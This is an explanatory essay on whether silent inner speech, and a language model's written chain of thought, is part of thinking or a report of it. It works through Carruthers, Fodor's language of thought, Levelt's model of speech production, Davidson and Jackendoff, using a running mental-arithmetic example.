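# Whether Verbal Reasoning Is Part of Thinking or a Report of It

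## The question and the terms it needs

People often talk themselves through sums, decisions and arguments, usually silently. Language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now write out long series of steps before they answer. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether these words are part of the thinking or describe thinking that happens in some other medium.

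Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head might silently say to herself, "Forty-seven times thirty is fourteen hundred and ten, forty-seven times six is two hundred and eighty-two, so it's sixteen hundred and ninety-two." Silently talking to oneself in a natural language, such as English or a sign language, is called inner speech, and most people seem to do a lot of it. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had volunteers wear headphones that beeped at random through the day and note what was in their minds at each beep. According to the philosopher Carruthers in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002), volunteers without schizophrenia reported inner speech at anywhere from 7% to 80% of their beeps, depending on the person, and most reported it at over half. The samples were small, and some people may have reported words only because they assume that thought comes in words.

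The words "fourteen hundred and ten" in her calculation could be a report of a result she has already reached. In that case, a process that doesn't use English works out the product, and she would have had the number without the words.

Repeating the words could also be a way to store the number. She needs 1,410 again in a few seconds, after working out 47 × 6, and the repetition keeps her from forgetting it. The philosopher Wade Munroe thinks this storage matters more than it seems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) explains his argument, repetition preserves only a sound, which she has to interpret as a number again when she adds. Without the sound, she has nothing to interpret and cannot finish.

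The words could also be the step itself. For anyone who learned multiplication tables by chanting them, "six sevens are forty-two" comes up as a sentence, with no earlier inkling of 42. Carruthers finds it plausible that people can do exact multiplication only by consciously manipulating imagined number symbols. Munroe goes further in *Talking to Ourselves*, arguing that people could not think about exact whole numbers at all without a number code, such as the English number words, and that the code carries those thoughts.

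She may be using speech for different purposes at different points. "Six sevens are forty-two" might be a step in the calculation, "fourteen hundred and ten" might help her remember a partial result, and the final "sixteen hundred and ninety-two" might only announce the answer.

### Vehicle and content

In this report, "thought" has Carruthers's meaning of a distinct state that can be true or false, causes other thoughts and behaviour, and has parts that recur in other thoughts. For example, the thought that 47 is odd and the thought that 47 is prime share a part. The usual examples of thoughts are beliefs, judgments and decisions, which philosophers call propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to something that can be true or false. The definition doesn't require thoughts to be sentence-like, and a mental image might carry one. Carruthers admits that the existence of thoughts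 in this sense is "hugely controversial", and invites doubters to read the rest of his argument as conditional on their existence.

The content of a thought is what it is about. Its vehicle is the physical or mental item that carries the content, as ink carries the content of a written sentence. The English "cat" and the French "chat" are different vehicles with the same content, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, and so are "1,410", "MCDX" and a row of beads on an abacus. A vehicle and its content can differ in almost any respect. *First mention of 'content/vehicle' distinction?*, a blog post on the history of the terms, quotes two examples from Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne, a person shouting "softly, on tiptoe" at the top of his lungs and gigantic pictures of microscopic objects.

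Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against inferring the properties of a thought's vehicle from those of its content, or the reverse. Two tempting arguments about inner speech make this mistake. An English sentence can state exactly what a map shows, so the fact that one states exactly what a person thought doesn't prove that she thought it in English. Similarly, a vinyl record contains only grooves but can still carry a speech in English, so the fact that a brain contains neurons and no sentences doesn't prove that nobody thinks in sentences.

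### Part of the thinking, or a cause of it

Words are constitutive of thinking if they are part of it, rather than a cause, result or description of it. Carruthers offers a fairly exact test for a single thought. An inner sentence is part of the thought when no other event in the mind or brain at that moment carries the same content, plays the thought's causal role and could exist without the sentence. If a wordless event already carries the content 1,410 and could have led her to the next step by itself, the sentence is not part of the thought.

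This is harder to establish than it sounds. If an experimenter makes her repeat "the, the, the" aloud while she multiplies, and she can no longer do the multiplication, that doesn't show that the words were part of her thinking. She would also fail if she ran out of oxygen, and nobody counts oxygen as part of arithmetic. The chanting may have taken away the place where she was storing 1,410, or it may just have used up attention. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa call the general mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is inferring that something is part of the thinking because it is causally connected to the thinker. They were criticizing the philosopher Andy Clark, who counts pencil and paper as part of the thinking of a person who uses them to do sums.

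In his storage argument, Munroe holds that the inner words are essential to the reasoning but does not infer that they are part of it. Carruthers is less careful at one point. He says that if certain learned inferences happen only in inner speech, we have good reason to call the sentences constitutive, "since it could not have taken place without them". That reason alone shows only that the sentences are necessary, as oxygen is. But just before this, he says that a person who takes a logic course may learn to move from sentence to sentence without learning to make the matching moves between the thoughts those sentences express. If that is right, the learned rule operates on the sentences, and it is fair to call them part of the inference. Carruthers therefore needs evidence for this claim about what the student learns.

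Some people can multiply without words, perhaps by picturing an abacus, but this also doesn't show that words merely report the thinking of people who do use them. Still, Carruthers is right that wordless thinking is a challenge for anyone who says the words are thinking. If people can think all the same things without words, a defender of that view has to identify something the sentence itself contributes.

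People who disagree about inner speech are also sometimes talking about stretches of thinking of different lengths. According to Carruthers, Clark thinks language takes part in long stretches of reasoning by easing the load on memory and giving people something to look back at and reconsider. This could be true even if each single thought has a wordless vehicle. The sentence "forty-seven times thirty is fourteen hundred and ten" might only express a thought, while the ten-second calculation that relies on it includes words among its parts.

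Claims about children raise a separate problem, because a child may need language to acquire an ability but not to use it later. Our multiplier learned her tables from a teacher who spoke, and could not have learned them without language, but that doesn't show whether she uses words when she multiplies at forty. Carruthers makes the same point about the finding that children with better language do better on false-belief tasks, which test whether a child can reason from another person's mistaken belief. Children who talk late also learn many other things late, and they would even if no child ever thought in words. He says the same of differences between languages. Speakers of Yucatec, a Mayan language that rarely marks plurals, tend to group objects by material, while English speakers tend to group them by shape. Learning a language may well shape such habits of attention, but people need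 not be using the words when they follow the habit.

### How strong a claim

Carruthers's main complaint about the whole debate is that people reject a weak claim because it reminds them of a strong one. He calls the view that language only carries thoughts into and out of the mind the communicative conception. The cognitive conception is the view that language also takes part directly in some thinking, and it comes in several strengths. His scale, from weakest to strongest, runs roughly like this:

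1. Language is a source of concepts. Nobody arrives at the concept of an electron or of DNA without other people's words.
2. Language is a tool that makes longer or more complicated reasoning possible.
3. Language is the medium of some human thinking, for instance of conscious reasoning, or of thinking that combines information from separate mental systems.
4. Language is, as a matter of fact, the medium of all human conceptual thinking.
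5. Language is conceptually necessary for thought, so that a thinker without language is as impossible as a married bachelor.

Almost everyone can accept that language is a source of concepts and a tool. This includes people who hold the communicative conception and believe that thought runs in its own inner code, called the language of thought or Mentalese. The serious dispute is over whether language is the medium of some thinking, and Carruthers defends a version of the claim that it is.

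Carruthers rejects the claim about all human conceptual thinking, which he finds in Dennett and in the linguist Derek Bickerton, largely because of what animals and early humans could do. A low-ranking male chimpanzee may spend months building an alliance with the second-ranking male until together they can oust the leader. Apes keep track of who has groomed whom and who has fallen out with whom, and they update this knowledge after a single event. That is hard to explain unless they represent individuals and relationships separately and can recombine them. He adds that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, made stone tools that required planning two or more blows ahead. The apes are better evidence, because the tool example assumes that *Homo erectus* had no language, while nobody doubts that wild chimpanzees lack it.

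The claim of conceptual necessity is different in kind, because no experiment on human brains could establish it. Its best-known defender is the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out the argument of Davidson's 1982 paper *Rational Animals*. Any propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs, having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and having that concept requires language. Davidson supported the second premise, the surprising one, by arguing that a belief can be mistaken, and that a creature with no grasp of this possibility merely responds to its surroundings. He thought creatures acquire that grasp by comparing their own view of a shared world with someone else's, which takes communication. In *Rational Animals* he also admitted that he did not know how to show there was no other way to acquire it, and in one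 summary of his view he said only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

Davidson's second reason concerns evidence. If a dog is waiting at the door for its owner, who is the tallest man in the street, nothing it does will settle whether it believes that its owner is coming or that the tallest man in the street is coming. A person could tell us. Davidson's general theory of mind leaves little room for saying that the dog has some definite belief and we can't find out which. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, describes the theory as interpretationism, the view that a creature has beliefs in virtue of being interpretable as having them, and that there is no further fact behind the best interpretation.

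Carruthers rejects the step from "we could not identify the thought" to "there is no thought", because he takes thoughts to be real states with causes and effects, which exist whether or not anyone can work out what they are. He spends about a page on this and says he does not expect to convince his opponents, so he is stating his starting point more than refuting them. Roskies engages more with Davidson's own assumptions. Davidson would credit a silent person with beliefs because of what that person does, and much animal behavior is just as open to interpretation, so he needs an independent reason to require speech. Roskies considers several readings of "the concept of belief" and finds that, on each consistent reading, the evidence from infants and animals counts against a premise of the argument.

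Another reason Davidson's argument doesn't settle the question about inner speech is that it concerns which creatures can have thoughts and leaves open what carries those thoughts. Even if he is right that only speakers think, each thought a speaker has while multiplying 47 by 36 might still be carried by something wordless.

The English philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Carruthers groups with Davidson, did address vehicles. In a 2001 lecture, *Language as Our Means of Communication*, which Manganaro introduces, he said that "thought needs a vehicle" and that the vehicle is often but not always language. A driver swerving to avoid a car thinks in imagery laid over the scene in front of him. Dummett allowed animals only this kind of thinking, which ties their thoughts to what they can currently perceive, while a person can stop in the street because she has remembered something she left at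 home. The months-long chimpanzee alliances are hard for this view to explain. Dummett is more persuasive about speech. In ordinary conversation, people mostly speak without first composing a thought and then translating it, and they may learn what they think by hearing themselves say it.

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token in the text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The software usually stores the activations for earlier tokens, and the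 network uses them when it processes later ones. When a user asks for 47 × 36, a model may give the answer at once, or it may first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and that 47 × 6 is 282. The text it writes before the final answer is its chain of thought. Researchers first got such text by asking for it or by showing models worked examples. Developers now train models to produce it, commonly by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer.

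The distinction between vehicle and content applies here too. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post for people who study the insides of neural networks, recommends distinguishing a content, such as a dog's head or a patch of fur, from its vehicle, which is whatever in the network stands for it, for example the activation of certain units. When a model writes out its steps, the text is another possible vehicle, outside the network. The digits "1,410" represent a number to the person reading them. They represent it for the model only if the computation that follows uses them as that number, and the activations may already have represented it.

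## The view that thought happens in another medium and words express it

According to the communicative conception, the woman multiplying 47 by 36 thinks in a medium other than English, and her inner words only express her thinking. Defenders of this view need to explain what the medium is and how thoughts in it are turned into words. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor described the medium in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and the Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt later worked out the conversion into words.

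### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor proposed that people think in Mentalese, an inner language that nobody speaks. Like English, it has words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this theory, a person who believes that whales are mammals has a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in her head, and she reasons from it and acts on it. If she only hoped that whales were mammals, the same sentence would play a different role in her thinking.

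Thinking is then a chain in which some Mentalese sentences cause others. "Whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" together cause "Moby Dick is a mammal". No part of the brain has to understand the sentences for this to work. To get from "P and Q" to "P", a mechanism only has to find the symbol for "and" and drop it and what comes after it, whatever P and Q are about. Logicians had already shown that rules that depend only on the form of symbols can lead reliably from true premises to true conclusions, and Alan Turing had shown how a machine could follow such rules. Fodor used both results to explain how the brain, a physical object, can have thoughts that follow sensibly from one another.

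In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett objected that a system can act on a belief without representing it anywhere. He had heard a designer say of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated this. Fodor answers by separating the rules from the things they operate on. The program has to represent the position on the board, but it can follow a rule without containing a statement of it.

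Fodor's best-known evidence is that people can think endlessly many related thoughts. Anyone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on, until the thought is too long to remember. A finite brain can't store all these thoughts in advance, but it can build them by applying a few rules repeatedly. Critics reply that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so there may be no infinite ability to explain. A related argument avoids this objection. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, though she may be unable to think that 56 + 138 = 194. We should expect this if her thought has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, which she can rearrange.

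Since the 1980s, critics have also argued that neural networks might produce the same abilities without inner sentences. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) note in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that the success of large language models has made people more optimistic about this alternative. They add that a network could itself implement a language of thought, so finding a network in the brain wouldn't refute Fodor.

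A bigger problem for the communicative conception is that English has the same kind of structure as Mentalese. If people thought in English sentences, anyone who could think "John loves Mary" could also think "Mary loves John", and for the same reason. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in *Natural language and thought*, even argues in the opposite direction. The creatures whose thinking is clearly unbounded are the ones that have languages, so he recommends looking for thoughts in public language before positing a hidden language. Fodor's arguments about structure show that thoughts have parts, but a separate argument is needed to show that those parts aren't English words.

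### Language as a way in and out

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor separated the mind's modules from its central systems. A module is a specialized system that handles one kind of information largely in isolation from the rest. Vision is the usual example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system makes no use of what you have learned. Understanding speech is similar, in that you can't decide to hear a sentence of your own language as mere noise. Central systems do the reasoning and deciding, and they can draw on anything the person knows. (Other theorists divide the central systems into modules as well.)

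On this view, language is an input and output module. It turns the sounds people hear into a form the central systems can use, and turns thoughts into sounds when people speak. The reasoning between these steps happens in Mentalese.

### From message to sound

In *Speaking*, Levelt (1989) applies the same idea within speech production, which he divides into specialized components that each take only one kind of input. He introduces them with a recorded college admissions interview in which an academic asks an applicant of about 18 whether *Othello* is a tragedy of circumstance or a tragedy of character. After a long silence the applicant says, "I, I don't know the way... play well enough, sir."

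He first had to decide what to do with his turn. Another interviewer had asked him almost the same question five or ten minutes earlier, and Levelt guesses that he was embarrassed and wondered whether to mention it. He decided to politely admit ignorance. Then he had to choose what information would convey this, and he chose the fact that he knew too little about the play to answer. He also had to decide what to present as the topic and what as new. Levelt calls the product of this planning the preverbal message, which has concepts and a structure but no words.

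The next step is grammar. The concepts in the message call up entries from the speaker's mental dictionary, which at this point supply only each word's meaning and grammatical behavior. "Know", for instance, needs a subject who knows and an object that is known. The applicant himself becomes the subject and the play the object, and the result is an ordered string of words that do not yet have sounds.

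The sounds come last, as his slip of the tongue suggests. He said "way" without thinking about ways, probably by blending "well" and "play", two words he had already selected and whose sounds he was retrieving at about the same moment. The sounds give him a plan for pronouncing the sentence, which his muscles carry out at about fifteen speech sounds a second.

With some hesitation, Levelt calls this plan "internal speech". Speakers are often unaware of it, so he adds that, strictly speaking, it is internal speech only to the extent that the speaker attends to it and interprets it, using the system that he uses to understand other people. For example, someone describing an arrangement of shapes said, "To the left side of the purple disk is a v-, a horizontal line". He seems to have stopped saying "vertical" after its first sound, before he could have heard the mistake, so he must have caught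 it in the plan.

That correction is good evidence that the speaker had something in mind besides the words, since he or she needed something other than "vertical" to compare "vertical" with. But it may have been a visual image of the line. Levelt thinks the mind uses several codes. When someone asks him the shape of his living-room table, he calls up an image and extracts from it that the table is round. He requires only that a message take a sentence-like form before the speaker puts it into words.

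Dummett's observation that people mostly speak without first composing a thought is less of a problem for this view than it seems. On Levelt's account, a speaker can start talking while still planning, so the applicant may have said "I" before he had decided on the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inner speech, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes a little further, holding that putting a thought into words can make the thought more precise.

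Levelt also concedes, awkwardly for this view, that English has already shaped the message behind an English sentence, even though the message itself contains no English. Speakers of a language with tenses must include information about time in every message, whether or not the time matters to them. In *Speech production*, Levelt (2000) says the finished message consists of concepts for which the speaker's language has words. Levelt leaves open whether people's thoughts are like this when they don't intend to speak.

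### Animals and infants

Levelt's account assumes a wordless message, so it can't prove that thought is wordless. The most familiar argument for wordless thought is that animals and babies think but have no natural language. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) point out that concepts, which language needs, are also useful for reasoning about the world, and other primates do some of that reasoning. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, suggests that chimpanzees and people who say they don't think in words might also have Mentalese.

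Experimenters have looked for logical reasoning in apes and infants by hiding a reward in one of two cups and showing that one cup is empty. An ape or infant that goes to the other cup may have reasoned "it's in A or B, it isn't in A, so it's in B", or it may just be avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with a reward in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner is certain to hold a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Avoiding the empty cup is no longer enough to pick the best one. Porot and Mandelbaum report that researchers still disagree about whether these tasks show logical reasoning or only an ability to imagine possible situations.

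Researchers also disagree about when infants can think "not". Some say by 12 months, and others say not until 17 to 19 months. Children understand negation in speech as early as 18 months. If the later estimate is right, there is hardly any period in which infants have the thought but lack the language for it.

Even if the early estimate is right and apes pass every test, humans may still do some of their thinking in language, just as money is part of trade now although people traded before it existed. The apes' success would refute only the claim that all thinking requires language, a claim Carruthers also rejects. Wordless thought may not be Mentalese, either. Rats seem to find their way with mental maps, and a map has no obvious way to represent a conditional such as "if the tenor is ill, the concert is off".

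### Learning a first language

A child who learns the word "dog" has to connect it with dogs, which seems to require that she can already think about dogs. In Fodor's version of this argument, learning a word means guessing what it means and testing the guess. The guess has to be in some language other than the one she is still learning. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*, add that she also needs a good deal of prior thinking to learn grammar, and some grasp of what other people have in mind.

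Fodor's version implies that nobody can learn a basic concept, because the guess must already contain it, and that infants must therefore be born with an immense stock of basic concepts. The psychologist Susan Carey, whom Porot and Mandelbaum cite, denies that learning a concept has to consist of guessing and testing. Her view avoids this implication, but it also removes Fodor's reason for saying that the infant's medium must be rich enough to express everything an adult can think.

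Infants need some medium of thought before they learn a language, but they may not depend on it later, just as a person can learn German from an English textbook and later speak it without relying on English. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique describe researchers who accept that the mind has plenty of structure before language but hold that adults use language to carry their more sophisticated thoughts.

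### Sentences that leave too much out

Fodor's 2001 argument from explicitness is more threatening because it is about adults who already have a language. A sentence is explicit if its words and grammar alone settle exactly what it means on every occasion. Fodor argued that the vehicle of a thought must be explicit and that sentences of natural languages aren't, so they can't be vehicles of thought.

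The sentence "John's car is empty" is ambiguous. It could be about the car John owns, the one he is driving or the one he likes best, and the car might be empty of people or of fuel. Someone who says the sentence to herself usually knows which meaning she intends, so her thought contains more than the sentence does.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique argue that the vehicle of thought must be explicit, meaning that it needs no interpretation. If someone thought in a language whose sentences needed interpreting, she would have to combine each sentence with facts about her situation, and the result would have to be in some medium. If that medium also needed interpreting, she would have to do it again. The process has to end in a medium that needs no interpretation, and that is the medium she really thinks in.

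One reply is that speakers can be explicit in English when they take the trouble, for example by saying "the car that John owns has nobody inside it". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique answer that "inside" needs specifying too, and that if the process ever ends, it probably ends in a sentence too long to use. Even "those leaves are green" can be true of fresh leaves in spring and, in some contexts, of dead leaves that somebody has painted. People also don't notice themselves thinking in such elaborate sentences, and their inner speech is often only two or three words long.

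Some philosophers of language reply that the grammar contains unpronounced slots. "All the students have gone on strike" would have a slot for which students are meant, and this slot seems to be visible in "In every department, all their students have gone on strike". But by the same reasoning, "your eyes are green" has a slot for the exact shade, which is hard to believe. Even if these slots exist, a thinker would still need the context to fill them.

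Others say that the sentence already expresses a complete but very general thought. "John is ready" would mean that John is ready for something. A stranger who overheard it might think that. But Vicente and Martínez-Manrique doubt that people normally have such thoughts, because nobody could use one to decide what to do.

These answers are good, and the argument seems to succeed against anyone who says that English words carry a whole thought by themselves. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suspect that a similar argument persuaded Carruthers, who by 2006 had stopped saying that language is the vehicle of thought. The argument is weaker against the claim that words are one part of the vehicle. The regress depends on the thinker having to make up for whatever her sentence omits by forming a second, complete representation. When she thinks "it's raining" and picks up an umbrella, she may not need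 to represent the place, because she will use the umbrella where she is. With John's car, something in her mind has to settle which car she means, but this could be a memory or an image combined with the sentence. Carruthers had proposed mixtures of words and images for thoughts such as "I want this chair to go there". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique doubt that an image could complete the thought about John's car, and ownership indeed doesn't look like anything. But if a wordless event supplied only the ownership, the sentence might still carry the rest of the thought.

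### Hearing only the sounds

The American linguist Ray Jackendoff argues that people often feel as if they think in words because the sounds are the only part of the process they are aware of. When our multiplier silently says "sixteen hundred and ninety-two", she experiences the sound of the words, while their meaning is a separate structure that her mind handles unconsciously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added a conscious feeling of meaningfulness, which might account for the difference between saying a sentence to oneself and saying nonsense syllables. The meaning itself remains unconscious, which Jackendoff admits is counterintuitive.

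There is good evidence that inner speech includes sounds. It resembles hearing oneself talk, and people can use it to tell that "blood" and "mud" rhyme despite their different spellings. This evidence leaves open whether inner speech includes anything else. To argue that meaning is separate, Jackendoff again relies on the animals and babies, and also on translation. In the words of the lecture summary at Indiana University's *Language, Meaning, and Rational Thought* (2011), "the same thought can be expressed in different languages". But different words can carry the same meaning, as "cat" and "chat" do, so an English speaker might still think the thought in English and a French speaker in French.

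Some of the volunteers who carried Hurlburt's beepers reported thinking a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols. These reports fit the communicative conception in general, because they seem to describe thought before it is put into words, but they conflict with Jackendoff's claim that thought itself is never conscious. Vicente, Martínez-Manrique and the philosopher Marta Jorba have suggested that in these cases a person starts to say something inwardly and stops at Levelt's message, before it has any sound, and that the message then becomes conscious. If they are right, people are sometimes aware of more than sounds. Jackendoff could answer that the volunteers misdescribed their experience, but he would then need a reason to trust people who report hearing an inner voice.

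### What inner speech is for

A defender of the communicative conception also has to explain why people tell themselves what they already think. Sometimes they are checking a sentence before saying it aloud, but they also talk to themselves when they don't intend to speak, for example to hold a number in memory. Jackendoff's broader answer is that giving a thought a pronunciation lets people attend to it consciously, which they couldn't otherwise do. In *Preliminaries to discussing how language helps us think*, Jackendoff (1995) adds that reasoning takes on the sequential order of language when people follow it consciously in words. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique similarly think that people talk to themselves to focus on a thought and to bring it back later. This would explain why a fragment such as "Keys!" is enough for a person who already knows what she means.

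All these uses let words affect what a person thinks next. She says "fourteen hundred and ten", understands it as she would understand somebody else, and continues in Mentalese. The communicative conception allows this, because the language module still only converts thoughts into words and words back into thoughts. "Six sevens are forty-two" is harder for it to explain. If the sentence comes up as a memorized string of sounds, there was no message for it to express. The defender has to say that she doesn't think the answer is 42 until she understands her own words. That keeps the thinking in Mentalese, but the sentence then causes the thought and so can't be a report of it.

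## The view that conscious thinking is done in sentences

When someone multiplies six by seven, the sentence "six sevens are forty-two", once they understand it, might be the thought that the answer is 42 rather than a cause of that thought. Carruthers defended this account in *Conscious thinking* (1998), arguing that people who reject it must also give up the idea that anyone ever consciously thinks that something is the case.

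His claim covers only conscious propositional thoughts, the kind a that-clause can report, such as the thought that 6 × 7 is 42. But he also accepts thinking in pictures as conscious, as when someone works out how to fit awkward boxes into the trunk of a car by picturing them. Unlike Davidson, he is only describing how human minds work.

### Language or elimination

The argument goes roughly like this:

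1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it immediately, without interpreting herself. She can't know other people's thoughts in this way.
2. A propositional thought either comes out in inner speech or doesn't. If it does, the inner speech either is part of the thought or merely expresses it.
3. If the inner speech merely expresses the thought, she has to interpret it to know what she is thinking, as she would interpret another person's speech. The thought is therefore not conscious.
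4. If the thought doesn't come out in inner speech, she also has to interpret herself to know about it, so it isn't conscious either.
5. If people have conscious propositional thoughts at all, then, sentences of a natural language are part of those thoughts.

So either people have conscious propositional thoughts in English or some other natural language, or they have no conscious propositional thoughts at all, a view called eliminativism about such thoughts. Carruthers prefers the first option but doesn't find the second absurd. We explain what people do by citing their beliefs and desires, and it isn't clear that these explanations need any of the beliefs to be conscious. Tyler Burge had argued that direct knowledge of our own thoughts is crucial to our being critical reasoners. Carruthers replied that our being critical reasoners in that sense may be an illusion.

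The conclusion follows from the steps, and it's hard to think of a possibility that step 2 leaves out. The doubtful parts are the requirement of direct knowledge and the two claims that people don't have it.

### Knowing a thought directly

Carruthers points out that consciously having a jealous thought is very different from realizing from your own behavior that you are acting out of jealousy. We also take a person's word about what she is thinking unless we have evidence against it. It would be odd to give her this authority if she were only interpreting her behavior as the rest of us do, but with more data.

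By "immediately" he means only without inferences that draw on what she believes about her circumstances or her other recent thoughts. A built-in mechanism that scanned her mind without using her beliefs would give her immediate knowledge in his sense, however much computing it did.

Someone could still use "conscious" more loosely, for any thought of their own that a person can report promptly and without noticing an inference. A thought that inner speech merely expresses could then be conscious, and nobody would have to choose between saying that conscious thinking is done in language and denying that it exists. Carruthers has little reply to this, except that the rest of his argument is conditional on his stricter usage. But most people believe that they know what they are thinking in some better way than by working it out quickly. The looser usage drops that belief, so his stricter one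 seems the one worth arguing about.

### When the words only express the thought

Suppose the multiplier says to herself, "I just have time to get to the bank." If a wordless thought produced this sentence, she can identify the thought only by working out what "bank" means, using what she knows, such as that there is no river nearby. She doesn't notice herself doing this, just as she wouldn't if a friend had said the sentence. She ends up with a representation of her thought put together from sounds and context.

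Carruthers denies that a thinker has direct knowledge of an intention she hasn't put into words, so he can't accept the objection that she knows which kind of bank she meant just because she meant it. Another objection is that the sentence gets its meaning from the thought that caused it and carries that meaning with it. He answers that the part of the mind that uses the sentence has no access to the thought behind it, because otherwise it wouldn't need the sentence to find out about the thought. Similarly, a speaker's thoughts cause her remarks, but that alone doesn't help a listener understand them.

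This answer is less convincing. A mind may need the sentence for something else, such as holding 1,410 in memory. In Levelt's theory, the preverbal message exists before there are any sounds, so the mind might pass on both together. Carruthers's evidence that the mind interprets the sounds afresh is an analogy with visual images. According to the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, the brain produces these images by feeding made-up input to the visual system, which interprets it in the usual way. In 1998 Carruthers knew of no similar work on inner speech.

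His own theory seems to have the same problem, since "bank" is ambiguous even if the sentence is the thought. He answers that the interpretation comes at a different point. If a wordless thought comes first, she interprets the sentence afterwards to find out what the thought was. If the sentence is the thought, she has interpreted it before it has any effects. She goes out of the door because of a sentence she has already heard as being about money, and there is no earlier thought for her to discover. She can also report such a thought by reusing its words. After saying inwardly "The world is getting warmer", she can add "I just thought that the world is getting warmer" without working out what the sentence means.

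This works only if the interpreted sentence causes what comes next without help from a wordless equivalent. Carruthers describes several ways this could happen. An unconscious thought in Mentalese might produce the sentence, which would then be a second, conscious instance of the same thought, with its own effects. Unconscious thinking might also use a silent form of natural language. He suggests Logical Form, which in the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory is the level of sentence structure that connects to the systems of thought and leaves out sound. For example, "Everyone loves someone" can mean that everyone loves the same person or that each person loves someone, possibly a different person, and Logical Form has a different structure for each meaning. A person might also decide to use a sentence as a premise from then on, as the philosopher Keith Frankish proposed.

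In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, a chapter of his 1996 book *Language, Thought and Consciousness*, Carruthers also guesses at how sentences could have acquired this power. An early human child who heard "If you see a snake, don't try to pick it up" would have benefited if the sentence had immediately acted as a belief, without being translated into Mentalese. That is possible, though a fast translation would have kept the child almost as safe. His only experimental evidence in 1998 was work by Berry and Broadbent on tasks that people could solve only while talking them through. This work shows at most that the words were necessary.

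### Thoughts that never reach words

Carruthers thinks that the volunteers who reported wordless thoughts to Hurlburt were interpreting themselves so quickly that they didn't notice. He relies on experiments in which people confabulated, sincerely giving invented explanations of their own behavior while feeling as if they were simply reporting. He admits that people might interpret themselves in those cases and know their thoughts directly in others. But then there would be two kinds of self-knowledge that feel exactly alike, and nobody has explained when we have each kind. He finds it simpler to suppose that we always interpret ourselves.

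Simplicity is a weak reason to deny that people know their wordless thoughts directly. Many of these experiments concern why people did or preferred something, and a person can be wrong about why she bought a car but right that she is now thinking about the insurance. Carruthers also describes a mechanism that would give people direct knowledge of wordless thoughts. Whenever the Mentalese for "whales are mammals" occurred as a judgment, the mechanism would copy it into a longer Mentalese sentence meaning "I have just thought that whales are mammals". He thinks people report their inner sentences in the same way. If this copying is so easy in English, it is odd to rule it out in Mentalese on grounds of simplicity.

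### What introspection can't tell us

A more popular argument for thinking in language is that we can hear ourselves doing it. Machery (2004), in *You Don't Know How You Think*, objects that this confuses the content of a thought with its vehicle. When the person multiplying hears "six sevens are forty-two" in her head, she can tell that she is representing an English sentence, but not what her mind is using to represent it, just as picturing a red barn doesn't tell her that anything in her head is red.

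Carruthers was open to this objection in 1996. In *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, he starts from the fact that much conscious thinking appears to take place in natural language, and infers that it really does, since that would best explain the appearance. He even says that people are aware of the form of their thoughts as well as the content. His 1998 argument is less vulnerable to the objection. He uses introspection to establish that inner speech exists, but says that hearing meaning in the words isn't enough to make them a thought. He concludes that conscious thinking is done in sentences by ruling out the alternatives.

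He could therefore reply to Machery that it doesn't matter what the brain uses to represent an English sentence, as long as that representation, together with its meaning, functions as the thought.

The reply is weaker if the mind attaches a Mentalese translation to the English sounds it hears, because the translation, rather than the English, may then lead to the next thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers now believes that inner speech has this mixed form, representing English sounds and carrying their meaning in Mentalese, and he makes Machery's point about introspection himself.

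### Carruthers changes his mind

A person can say "Grass is purple" to herself without believing it. In the 1996 chapter *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, Carruthers says that an inner sentence is a judgment only if it has the right causes and effects, for example if it tends to put its content into long-term memory. He concedes that he doesn't know what gives one sentence the role of a judgment and another the role of idle fantasy, and he doubts that people can always tell which is which without interpreting themselves. But if a person has to interpret herself to know that she is judging, then by his own standard the judgment isn't conscious, even if the sentence is.

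He later extended this view to all judgments and decisions. In an essay for the National Humanities Center (2011), he argued that knowledge of our own thoughts is "just as interpretive" as knowledge of other people's. In *The Centered Mind* (2015), Carruthers says that conscious thinking always uses sensory images, including the sounds of inner speech, and that attention keeps these images active in working memory. The mind can bind concepts into the images, and we then experience ourselves as judging or deciding. In his view, our actual beliefs, goals and decisions operate in the background and are never conscious.

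He thus accepts the one of his two earlier options that he had recommended against. He still thinks that a conscious thought must be one we know without interpretation, but he now denies that any judgment or decision meets that standard. In an interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he adds that another popular standard, from global workspace theory, gives the same result. On that theory, a state is conscious if it is in working memory and available to the rest of the mind, and he thinks that only contents with a sensory basis enter it.

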